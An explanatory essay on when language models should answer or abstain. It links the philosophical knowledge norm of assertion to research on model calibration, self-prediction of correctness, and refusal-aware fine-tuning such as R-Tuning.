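# Deciding when a language model should answer or abstain by checking its answers from outside

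## The knowledge norm and the idea of checking answers from outside

Many people now look things up with a language model, a computer program that produces text. Its answers are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong. Developers call a confident, plausible and false answer a hallucination. One remedy is to have the model abstain or hedge when a flat answer would probably be wrong. It abstains by saying something like "I don't know", and it hedges by adding a marker of uncertainty to its answer, such as "probably" or a stated percentage.

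For that to work, something has to separate the questions the model should answer from those on which it should abstain. The model might do this itself, if it can predict well enough which questions it will answer correctly. The alternative is external validation, which means checking whether an answer is correct using evidence other than the model's own report about itself. That evidence can come from an answer key, an encyclopedia or a human expert.

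According to the knowledge norm of assertion, a philosophical standard for unqualified claims, one should assert something only if one knows it. This is a strict standard for a language model, and meeting it also seems to require the self-knowledge that external validation is meant to do without.

### The norm and the evidence for it

To assert is to claim that something is the case, which English speakers normally do with an unqualified declarative sentence. Williamson (2000), in *Knowledge and Its Limits*, gives the rule for assertion as "One must: assert p only if one knows p", where p is any proposition. He compares it to the rules of a game. A speaker who asserts without knowing has still made an assertion, though a faulty one, just as a tennis player who breaks a rule is still playing tennis. The fault is like giving an order without the rank to give it, and need not be moral. Since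 nobody can know a falsehood, the norm rules out every false assertion. It also rules out true assertions that are only lucky guesses.

Much of the support for the knowledge norm comes from how people talk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* traces one observation to G. E. Moore, who found it absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do." The sentence contains no contradiction, since something can be true without a given person knowing it. Williamson uses the norm to explain why asserting it is still wrong. Under the norm, a speaker may assert "p, and I don't know that p" only if she knows the whole sentence, which requires knowing each half. To know the first half, she must know p. But she can know the second half only if it is true, and then she doesn't know p. So nobody can ever properly assert the sentence, even when it is true. A rule that required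 only good evidence would seem to allow it, because one can have good evidence for p and also good evidence that one doesn't know it.

Peter Unger pointed out that someone who says "p", is asked "How do you know?" and answers "Well, probably p" has retreated to a weaker claim. Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, adds that hedges are tied to knowledge in particular. "Perhaps Amia went home early, but I don't know that she did" is fine. "Perhaps Amia went home early; indeed, I know this" is bizarre, because a speaker who knows has no reason to hedge. Abstentions fit the same pattern. People who can't say when a meeting starts reply "I don't know", although the question was about the meeting and not about what they knew.

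This is good evidence that flat assertion and knowledge are linked in ordinary talk, but weaker evidence that the rule requires knowledge rather than something similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* reports several attempts to derive the same oddities from a rule of justification or from general principles of conversation. It adds that "How can you be certain?" is also a natural challenge, which by the same reasoning would make certainty the rule.

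### Following the norm and knowing that one knows

The knowledge norm permits a speaker to assert p if she knows p, and its wording does not mention self-knowledge. But to follow the norm deliberately, she has to judge what she knows. If she is asked ten questions, she must judge for each one whether she knows the answer. Benton describes a secondary norm that comes with the first, which is that a speaker should refrain from asserting whenever she judges that she does not know.

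An optimistic view of how well speakers can tell what they know relies on the KK principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* gives two versions of it. In the simple version, whoever knows that p also knows that she knows it. In the more careful version, she is at least in a position to know that she knows it, for instance by reflecting. If the principle held, a careful speaker could tell, for anything she knew, that she knew it.

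It would still not show her that she doesn't know. Williamson imagines someone who looks out on a winter's day and sees what looks exactly like snow but is foam put there by a film crew. He does not know that there is snow outside, because there is none, and he cannot notice that he doesn't know. If he says that there is snow, he speaks reasonably but still breaks the rule. Williamson accepts the consequence that speakers are not always in a position to know whether they know, and so not always in a position to know whether they may assert.

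Meeting the norm is therefore different from guiding oneself by it, and a speaker may do the first without the second. On a reliabilist theory, knowledge is roughly true belief that comes from a reliable process. A person could have such a process without being aware of it, so she might know that p but be unable to tell that she knows it. If somebody else studied her record and arranged for her to speak only on topics where the process is reliable, she might keep to the norm without having to sort what she knows from what she doesn't. Philosophers dispute whether this would count as keeping to the norm, but if it does, external validation could be a way to meet the norm and not just a workaround.

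### What a model stores, and why it answers anyway

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model predicts each next piece of a very large body of text from the pieces before it. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) to make the pieces that actually came next more probable. Only these parameters remain of the text afterwards, and they include no index for looking up whether a particular fact is there.

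"Having" a fact is also a matter of degree. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, or the same passage followed by a question. It counted the fact as known only if the model usually gave the right answer to all four questions about it, which varied the wording and also reversed the direction. For example, a model may report correctly where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, yet could not recall 25 to 33 percent without "thinking" (generating intermediate text before the answer). Thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had encoded but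 could not recall directly. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so the encoding figures are little guide to how well models encode obscure facts. The results do show that a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks the fact, since it may answer correctly when the question is phrased differently or when it can think first. For the same reason, one right answer is poor evidence that the model will answer the next phrasing correctly.

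Language models also produce answers when they lack the relevant fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. A model answers by computing how probable each possible next piece of text is, picking one, and repeating. This procedure yields some text for any question, and after a question about a birthday the probable text is a date. The model produces "I don't know" only if training has made that text probable at that point.

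Kalai and colleagues also proved a lower bound on such errors. Take a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones, and use the pretrained model's own probabilities to sort them. Then, for the model as a generator of text,

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

where V and E are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that the authors expect to be small after pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern. For people whose birthdays never appeared in the text, sorting is close to a coin toss, so the first term is close to 1. V/E is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The bound then says that nearly every such birthday the model generates will be wrong. A related result covers facts that appear only once: if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly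 once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Spelling and grammar escape, because their patterns recur.

The result assumes training text free of errors, so bad data cannot be the whole explanation for hallucination. The result also does not imply that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that always printed "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be a very bad model of the text.

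After pretraining, fine-tuning further adjusts the same parameters using a much smaller set of examples, typically questions paired with target answers. It mostly changes how the model responds, including whether it answers a question instead of continuing it, what tone it uses, and when it declines. Fine-tuning is a risky way to add facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stick to What You Know* that a target answer may contain facts the pretrained model never firmly stored, so learning to imitate it trains the model to go beyond what it knows. When they limited the target answers to what two small open models could already supply, the models hallucinated less. Learning new facts can also make a model less accurate about old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented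 name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, and then began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it the same thing about a meaningless label, "Loc_fcfb42", did not cause such mistakes.

Developers also train models on human ratings, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) the raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Most tests of model quality also favor guessing. They give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, blame this kind of scoring for the hallucinations that persist in the best models. Unless developers intervene, very little in the process teaches a model to abstain when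 it doesn't know the answer.

### Where an outside check can enter

A developer has reference answers, documents, and time to compare, all of which the program lacks when it answers alone. The developer can use them in four places.

1. The training labels. The developer puts many questions to the model, compares each answer with a reference, and gives it a correctness label, right or wrong. Fine-tuning examples can then pair the questions that the model missed with "I don't know" or an expression of doubt.
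2. The reward. In reinforcement learning the program tries out answers, and a scoring rule decides which kinds become more probable. The rule can take points away for an answer that a check finds wrong, and none for an abstention.
3. The threshold for answering. Here the model itself can stay as it is. Each draft answer gets a confidence score, and the developer uses held-out questions, whose answers are on file but played no part in training, to find the score above which answers are right often enough. Below it, the system abstains.
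4. The moment of answering. The system looks up sources on the user's own question and compares the draft with them before anything reaches the user.

The threshold is a check from outside even when the confidence score comes from inside the model, because the developer can test the score against held-out answers. Those answers show how often the model is correct at a given score, so the developer can tell when a score is unrelated to correctness and therefore useless.

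Of the checks listed, only retrieval examines the answer the user is about to get. Labels, rewards and thresholds are all based on other questions, so they help only as far as the user's question resembles those. An auditor therefore has to test the finished system on unseen questions and tally its responses.

### What to count

Suppose an auditor asks a system 100 questions and compares each reply with a reference. An answer is correct if it agrees with the reference and wrong if it conflicts with it. Suppose also that every hedge takes the form "I'm about 60 percent sure that it's so-and-so".

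| Reply | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flat answer | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Hedged answer | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Abstention | – | – | 20 |
| All replies | 66 | 14 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, here 80 percent if hedged answers count. Selective risk is the share of its answers that are wrong, here 14 out of 80, or 17.5 percent. The two should be read together because a system can reduce its risk to almost zero by answering very few questions. If only unhedged answers count, coverage falls to 60 percent and risk to 10 percent, so an auditor has to state how hedged answers are counted.

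Calibration is agreement between stated or estimated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. The hedges in the table are well calibrated, because 12 of the 20 answers given at "60 percent" were right. Good calibration does not make them good answers to any particular question. A system that assigned 60 percent confidence to every answer and was right 60 percent of the time would also be calibrated, but its confidence levels would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

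If the system could not abstain, it might get 5 of the 20 remaining questions right and 15 wrong. Its accuracy over all 100 questions would then rise from 66 to 71 percent, but its wrong answers would increase from 14 to 29. A ranking by accuracy alone would place the version that always answers above the one that abstains. Abstaining also has a drawback, because it loses the 5 correct answers. Abstaining on questions the model would have answered correctly is called over-refusal.

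If a model's flat answers count as assertions, the 6 wrong ones break the knowledge norm, since nobody can know a falsehood. The 54 correct ones are harder to judge because some may be lucky guesses. A model that picks a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries, and no one would call that knowledge, but it would still count as a correct answer in the table. Do outside checks make a model more reliable on questions whose answers nobody has checked in advance, without giving up too much coverage? If they do, is that reliability enough to satisfy the norm?

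## How well language models can tell when they are right

Developers would need outside checks less if a model could tell which of its answers were right. In 2022, it seemed that large models mostly could.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size in almost all cases. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

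For open questions, the researchers used two measures. In the first, they showed a model an answer it had written and asked whether the answer was true or false. They took the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence. Without worked examples, this confidence usually stayed near 50 percent, but with 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated. Answers that scored above 50 percent were right far more often than the model's answers overall.

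For the second measure, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, recorded the share that were right, and trained the model to predict that share from the question alone, before it answered. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model usually gets right than to a randomly chosen one that it usually gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

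This skill carried over unevenly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, the model scored 0.93 on basic arithmetic but only 0.62 on school mathematics problems, and its probabilities were often far off on unfamiliar tasks. They did change sensibly with new information. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its estimated chance of answering correctly was 18 percent. The estimate rose to 78 percent when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall in front of the question.

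### Why good calibration is not introspection

Introspection here means a model's access to facts about itself that an outside observer with the same data would lack. A model can be well calibrated without introspection. A quizmaster can often predict which questions a contestant will miss, because some questions are hard for nearly everyone. A model could likewise predict its own mistakes by estimating how hard each question is, a possibility Kadavath and colleagues raised about their own results.

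In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) describe an experimenter taking a sleeper's temperature. If the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and says he has a fever, he is right about himself, but anyone else in the room could have read it too. They propose using the term "introspection" only when a system learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less.

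Researchers tested whether four models could detect a setting that controls how random their word choices are. Each model wrote a sentence and then guessed whether the setting was high or low. The models nearly always guessed "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the setting was. They were also no better at guessing about their own sentences than about those of other models, because they based their guesses on the text, which anyone could read.

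Testing whether a model can introspect about its correctness requires comparing its predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it, with both given the same record to learn from.

### Models predicting themselves and each other

Kadavath and colleagues ran a small version of this test. They compared two models, A and B, of the same design and size but trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average confidence that it would be right was 46 percent on the questions only it got right and 41 percent on those only B got right. Model B's was 48 percent on the questions only it got right and 41 percent on those only A got right. Each model's confidence therefore reflected something specific to that model, but only slightly.

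They then trained both models on both records. A had no advantage in predicting its own successes, as both models scored an AUROC of 0.863. B did predict its own successes better than A did, scoring 0.872 to A's 0.846.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with larger models. They tested two openly available models, Meta's Llama3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Each model answered the questions in free text, and a grader with the answer key marked every answer right or wrong. They then fine-tuned both models on roughly 10,000 of these marked examples to predict whether a named model would be right, and tested them on about 3,500 other questions. One version of the predictor received only the question, and the other also received the model's answer.

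| Whose answers | Predictor | Accuracy, answer hidden | AUROC, answer hidden | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

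Llama predicted its own success with 77.6 percent accuracy when the answer was hidden, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2 percent. This near tie is weak evidence because Llama gets 78.3 percent of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well. AUROC is more informative because a constant prediction scores only 0.5. On AUROC, Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting Llama's success and clearly better at predicting its own. Averaged over both targets, models scored about 0.01 higher when predicting themselves than when predicting each other, which is consistent with a small advantage in self-prediction but doesn't establish one.

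Once the models were shown Llama's answer, Qwen predicted whether it was correct much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since a predictor that has the right answer can detect that another answer conflicts with it. For checking a written answer, a second model's greater knowledge of the subject is more useful than the first model's information about itself.

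Fine-tuning might have masked some of the models' existing self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five smaller models without fine-tuning. The strongest, Qwen3-8B, was the best predictor of correctness for all five, and it predicted the other four models' correctness better (0.82 to 0.84) than its own (0.79). They concluded that predicting correctness is largely a general skill, and then built a single predictor for many models.

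### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that comparisons of this kind can miss self-knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

Before a language model starts writing its answer to a question, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers. Ashuach and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B answer three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained a self-probe, which used the model's own hidden states from reading the question to predict whether it would answer correctly. They also trained outside probes, which made the same prediction from a different model's hidden states for the same question. If a model's hidden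 states contain private information about whether it will be right, its self-probe should predict this more accurately than the outside probes.

On the full test sets, probes trained on a model's own hidden states mostly did not predict whether its answers were correct better than the best probe trained on another model's hidden states. Gemma was the only exception on factual questions, but its hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting whether the other two models were correct. This suggests that Gemma's hidden states are more informative in general, rather than that Gemma has self-knowledge. On mathematics, no model's own hidden states gave an advantage.

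But any two of the models had the same result, both right or both wrong, on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics problems. Suppose a probe perfectly predicts whether Gemma will be right from Gemma's states, and uses no information about Llama. It would still predict Llama's result correctly on about 80 of 100 factual questions and incorrectly on the other 20. The self-probe would have little chance to show an advantage, because Gemma's private information would predict most of Llama's results too.

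Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes again, without retraining them, on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. In this subset, Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong, so a probe trained on the subset with Gemma's states could have learned simply to reverse Gemma's signal.

The self-probes now did better on facts for all three models and all three collections, and each difference was statistically significant. They still had no advantage on mathematics. On one collection of school word problems, the outside probes often did better, although that comparison used only about 140 to 220 questions per pair of models.

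The self-probe's advantage on facts is small. Ashuach and colleagues found that it covered about 5 percent of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score. When they added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as another outside source, the gains for the three original models were 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, and seven of the nine gains remained significant. Together, those gains and percentages imply that the self-probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed questions. Even at the best layers they stayed below 0.6. Part of the self-probes' advantage also comes from the outside probes doing badly, because anything they had learned about the other model's success leads to wrong predictions on these questions. The experiment is good evidence that private information about factual correctness exists, but a developer could not rely on these self-probes to decide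 when a model should abstain.

The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense, because whether a model can supply somebody's birthday depends on what it stored, which varies from one model to the next. The difficulty of a mathematics problem lies more in the problem itself, where any competent reader can see it. The results by layer fit this explanation. On factual questions, the self-probe's advantage was absent in the early layers and grew between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through the model, where earlier research places the recall of facts.

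Much of the probes' signal came from whether the topic was familiar. When the researchers stripped each question down to its names and nouns, the probes kept between 54 and 75 percent of their above-chance performance on the factual collections but fell to chance on the school word problems.

A probe is also an outside instrument. Its success shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses that information when it writes an answer or states its confidence. The information is private only with respect to other models, since a developer who can read the hidden states can use it too.

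### Recall is not truth

Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model. Even a model with perfect access to its own workings could have no way to detect that something it learned is false.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned. They gave Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model of similar size about 12,300 factual sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may wrongly complete this one with "Chicago" because it has learned a strong association between Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in its training text. A model that has stored nothing about a Brenda Johnston may still name Portland as her birthplace, without any such association.

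To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as association-driven. Existing detection methods separated Llama's other errors from correct answers well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For association-driven errors, the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69, no better than chance at the low end.

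The sorting rule guarantees some of this resemblance because it selects errors in which the name matters as much as it does in correct answers. But the researchers also found the resemblance when they disturbed parts of the computation that the rule had not used. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago is in much the same position as Williamson's observer of the fake snow, because neither has an internal sign of the error.

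Association-driven errors also occur on popular topics. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, Llama answered correctly 52 percent of the time and made association-driven errors 14 percent of the time, which is nearly three in ten of its mistakes. For the least-read subjects, 1 percent of its answers were association-driven errors and 94 percent were errors without a strong association. A rule that abstains on unfamiliar subjects would catch most of the errors without a strong association but few of the association-driven ones.

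Models also have trouble choosing among several of their own answers to one question. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a 2026 paper on calibrating reasoning models, a probe separated questions that two models could answer from those they couldn't. Among different answers to the same question, its AUROC fell to about 0.65 for one model and 0.64 for the other, no better than counting how often each answer came up. The probe could help a system decide whether to attempt a question, but not reliably which answer to give.

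### What models report about themselves

Hidden states might contain more than a model can put into words, so what models say about themselves needs its own tests.

Grammar is a convenient test because researchers can measure what a model has learned without asking it. A model that has learned a rule of English should give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) computed these probabilities for 21 open models and also asked each model which sentence was better. Both methods gave mostly correct judgments, but they agreed only weakly on individual pairs.

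If a model can introspect, its stated judgments should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. But we would expect some of this advantage even without introspection, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. The researchers therefore included nearly identical models that differed only in the random numbers from which their training began. After accounting for similarity between models, they detected no better match between a model's judgments and its own probabilities. The models had learned grammar and could answer questions about it, but their answers were not reports of the probabilities they used to produce sentences.

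Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-reports about behavior more widely by asking 12 models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning, to predict how often they would do things like give in to a user's objections or break a policy. Across nine evaluations, the average correlation between predicted and measured rates was only 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar correlation, 0.28. The predictions seemed to reflect a general theory of how AI systems behave, with little information about how each model differed from it.

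One of the nine evaluations concerned correctness, measuring how well each model did on different subjects. When the models could see the test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with the results at 0.43, and their predictions about AI agents in general at 0.40. The other models' measured success rates predicted the results far better, at 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to a particular model. Even excellent self-knowledge would therefore have added little here, for the same reason that agreement hid the signal in Ashuach and colleagues' full test sets.

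Other models' confidence is informative about individual questions too. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) describes an experiment that measured a typical model's confidence by asking it 20 times whether it would get a question right and taking the share of "yes" replies. The average of single yes-or-no judgments from many models predicted the typical model's success better on all but one of the benchmarks, where the two were almost level. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes, which makes the average hard to match, but a model with substantial private information should still have done about as well.

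Models may still have some access to their internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers injected a pattern representing a concept, such as "bread", into a model's hidden states and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. In one setting, Google's Gemma3-27B answered yes in 11 percent of the trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. After the researchers removed a component linked to refusing requests, detection rose to 64 percent and false alarms to 7 percent.

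Studies conflict on whether models can predict their own behavior. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on the first model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) likewise found that a model's explanations of its answers helped others predict its behavior more than explanations from different models that gave the same answers. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. The survey calls the overall evidence mixed. The positive results concern planted concepts and future behavior, and a model could do well on both without being able to tell a true answer from a false one.

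### How much a developer can rely on

A model's confidence is useful for deciding whether to attempt an answer. Predictors trained on similar questions reached an AUROC of roughly 0.73 to 0.87 on exam and trivia questions before seeing any answer. Most of that performance comes from how hard or unfamiliar the question is, so another model can often make the prediction equally well. The experiments found a slight signal available only to the model itself for facts, and none for mathematics. Confidence is a weak guide for picking the best of several answers, and it can provide no signal for errors that rest on a strong false association.

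These grades are best supported for open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Blandfort and Pawar also tested larger systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found that their self-reports were not detectably more accurate, but most of those reports were about behavior. The strongest models of late 2026 may have better access to their own correctness. Testing this would require comparing their predictions with another model's, especially on questions where the two models' results differ, because good calibration alone wouldn't show it.

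## Fine-tuning on questions the model got right and wrong

Refusal-aware tuning uses the outside check to label the training data. The developer fine-tunes the model to abstain or express doubt on the questions it got wrong, and hopes it will do the same on new questions it would otherwise get wrong.

### How R-Tuning works

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, set out a version that later researchers often use as their baseline. It has five steps.

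1. The developer puts each training question to the model once.
2. A program compares the answers with the reference answers. Questions the model got right go into a "certain" set and the others into an "uncertain" set.
3. Each question becomes a training example, made up of the question, the reference answer, and a follow-up asking whether the model is sure it answered accurately. Examples in the certain set end with "I am sure", and those in the uncertain set with "I am unsure".
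4. The developer fine-tunes the model on both sets together.
5. When a new question arrives, the model answers it, and the program adds the follow-up and the words "I am". The probability that the model gives to "sure" as the next word, combined with the probability it gave to its answer, serves as a confidence score.

Zhang and colleagues call this padding, because the expression of certainty is added after the answer rather than replacing it. If a model answers in step 1 that Blaine Willenborg was born in New York, and the reference answer is Miami, the training example will be "Miami" followed by "I am unsure". The model is never trained on a wrong answer followed by doubt, so it has to learn from the question alone when doubt is appropriate. It also learns to state a fact it couldn't supply before, and Becker and colleagues found that models hallucinated less when training avoided this.

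The alternative to padding is replacement, which swaps the reference answer for one of 16 phrases such as "The answer is unknown" whenever the model was wrong. This teaches the model to abstain instead of hedging, as it learns to do with padding. Zhang and colleagues preferred padding because it uses all the reference answers and produces both an answer and a confidence score, so the developer can decide later how much confidence to require.

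### What the first experiments found

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. They trained on half of the subjects in each collection, then tested on new questions from those subjects (in-domain) and on questions from the other half (out-of-domain). For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the reference answers alone.

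Their main measure was average precision. To compute it, they ranked a model's answers from most to least confident. At each right answer, they calculated the share of answers up to and including that one that were right, then averaged those shares. For example, if four ranked answers are right, right, wrong and right, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average is 0.92. If the wrong answer comes first, the shares are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average drops to 0.64.

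R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary tuning in 10 of the 12 comparisons, though its lead on in-domain ParaRel questions was less than half a point for every model. On in-domain MMLU questions, LLaMA-13B had an average precision of 68.87 out of 100 after R-Tuning and 51.93 after ordinary tuning. On out-of-domain ParaRel questions, LLaMA-7B scored lower after R-Tuning, at 74.61 compared with 78.08. Average precision also rises when a model gets more questions right, so the 17-point gain on MMLU may not come entirely from confidence scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones.

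The replacement version is easier to judge because its abstentions can be counted. On in-domain ParaRel questions, LLaMA-13B answered 44 percent and got 87 percent of those right, which is 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 56 abstentions per 100 questions. The ordinarily tuned model answered everything and got about 67 right and 33 wrong, so replacement removed about 28 wrong answers and lost about 28 right ones. The smallest model learned nothing useful about MMLU. It answered 6 percent of the in-domain questions and got 22 percent of those right, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing among the four options.

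R-Tuning did much better on questions with no answer. When asked about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called a "Leogoteo", its padded 13-billion-parameter model declined 98 percent of the time, while the ordinarily tuned model declined 2 percent of the time. But this test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100 percent.

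### What the reference answers add

Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting the questions without an answer key. They asked the model each question 10 times and measured how much its answers varied, using the entropy

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the 10 replies that gave answer a. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers gives about 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest entropy became the uncertain set. This variant scored higher than standard R-Tuning in 8 of the 12 comparisons, including all six on ParaRel. However, the training examples still contained the reference answers, so the variant needed no key for the sorting but still needed one for the training.

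Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, did not use an answer key in either step. They measured the probability a model assigned to the words of its own answer. They trained the model to say "I'm not sure" where this confidence was low and to repeat its original answer otherwise. They compared the result with a version that used correctness labels to decide where the model should abstain, and adjusted the label-free version to answer about as many questions.

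They detected no difference between the versions with and without labels for any of six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of wrong answers fell from 44.5 percent to 14.9 percent with labels and to 16.4 percent without them. But the test was too small to rule out a modest difference, because the label-free models answered only 8 to 38 percent of the 700 test questions, which is as few as about 56 answers.

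An answer key lets a developer find answers that are confident but wrong, which the label-free method would train the model to repeat. But even when trained on these mistakes, the model may be unable to apply what it learns from them to other questions. Cheang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with the two kinds of error they had distinguished, those driven by a strong false association and those without one. They trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced errors without a strong association, and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right.

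The tuned model refused 82 percent of new questions that had produced errors without a strong association, but only 28 percent of those that had produced association-driven errors. That was close to the 29.5 percent it refused among questions it had answered correctly. Training directly on association-driven errors raised refusals on new questions of that kind only to 33 percent. Every training label was correct, but the model could apply the labels to new questions only if its errors had something recognizable in common, and association-driven errors apparently did not.

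An answer key helps a developer decide how often a model should abstain. A rule that marks the less consistent half of the questions as uncertain doesn't account for the model's accuracy. If the model gets 80 of 100 questions right, it can answer at least 30 of the 50 marked uncertain. Asaria and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the number of answers to that of the labeled version, so an answer key still determined how cautious their label-free models were. Their result suggests that ranking questions by a model's confidence is about as useful as sorting them by labels, but a developer still needs outside evidence to choose the cutoff.

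### Lucky guesses in the training labels

Some of the answers labeled "right" are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and picks at random on the other 40. It will guess about 10 of those correctly. The certain set then contains about 70 questions, one in seven of which the model guessed. The uncertain set contains the roughly 30 questions it guessed wrong, which are the same kind of question as the 10 it guessed right.

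How much this matters depends on what "I am sure" is supposed to mean. If the developer wants it to predict how likely an answer is to be correct, the labels are fine. A model that learned from them perfectly would give "sure" a probability of 25 percent on questions where it can only guess, and it would be right on a quarter of those. If "sure" is supposed to mean that the model knows the answer, the 10 "sure" labels given for lucky guesses are false.

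An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, argue that such labels also do practical harm, because contradictory examples make it harder for the model to learn the intended boundary. They add that the opposite mistake also occurs, when a model knows the answer but puts it in a form that the grader rejects. One remedy is to ask each question 10 times and keep only those the model gets right every time or wrong every time. Random guessing among four options gets all 10 right about once in a million times, so this removes nearly all questions the model got right by guessing at random. But a model that always picks option B when it doesn't know the answer will still be right all 10 times whenever B is correct.

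The filter also works poorly on multiple-choice questions. The chance of guessing wrong 10 times in a row is about 6 percent, so the filter would keep only 2 of the 40 guessed questions as examples of uncertainty. An and colleagues used open-ended questions, where the filter loses fewer examples because guesses are rarely right.

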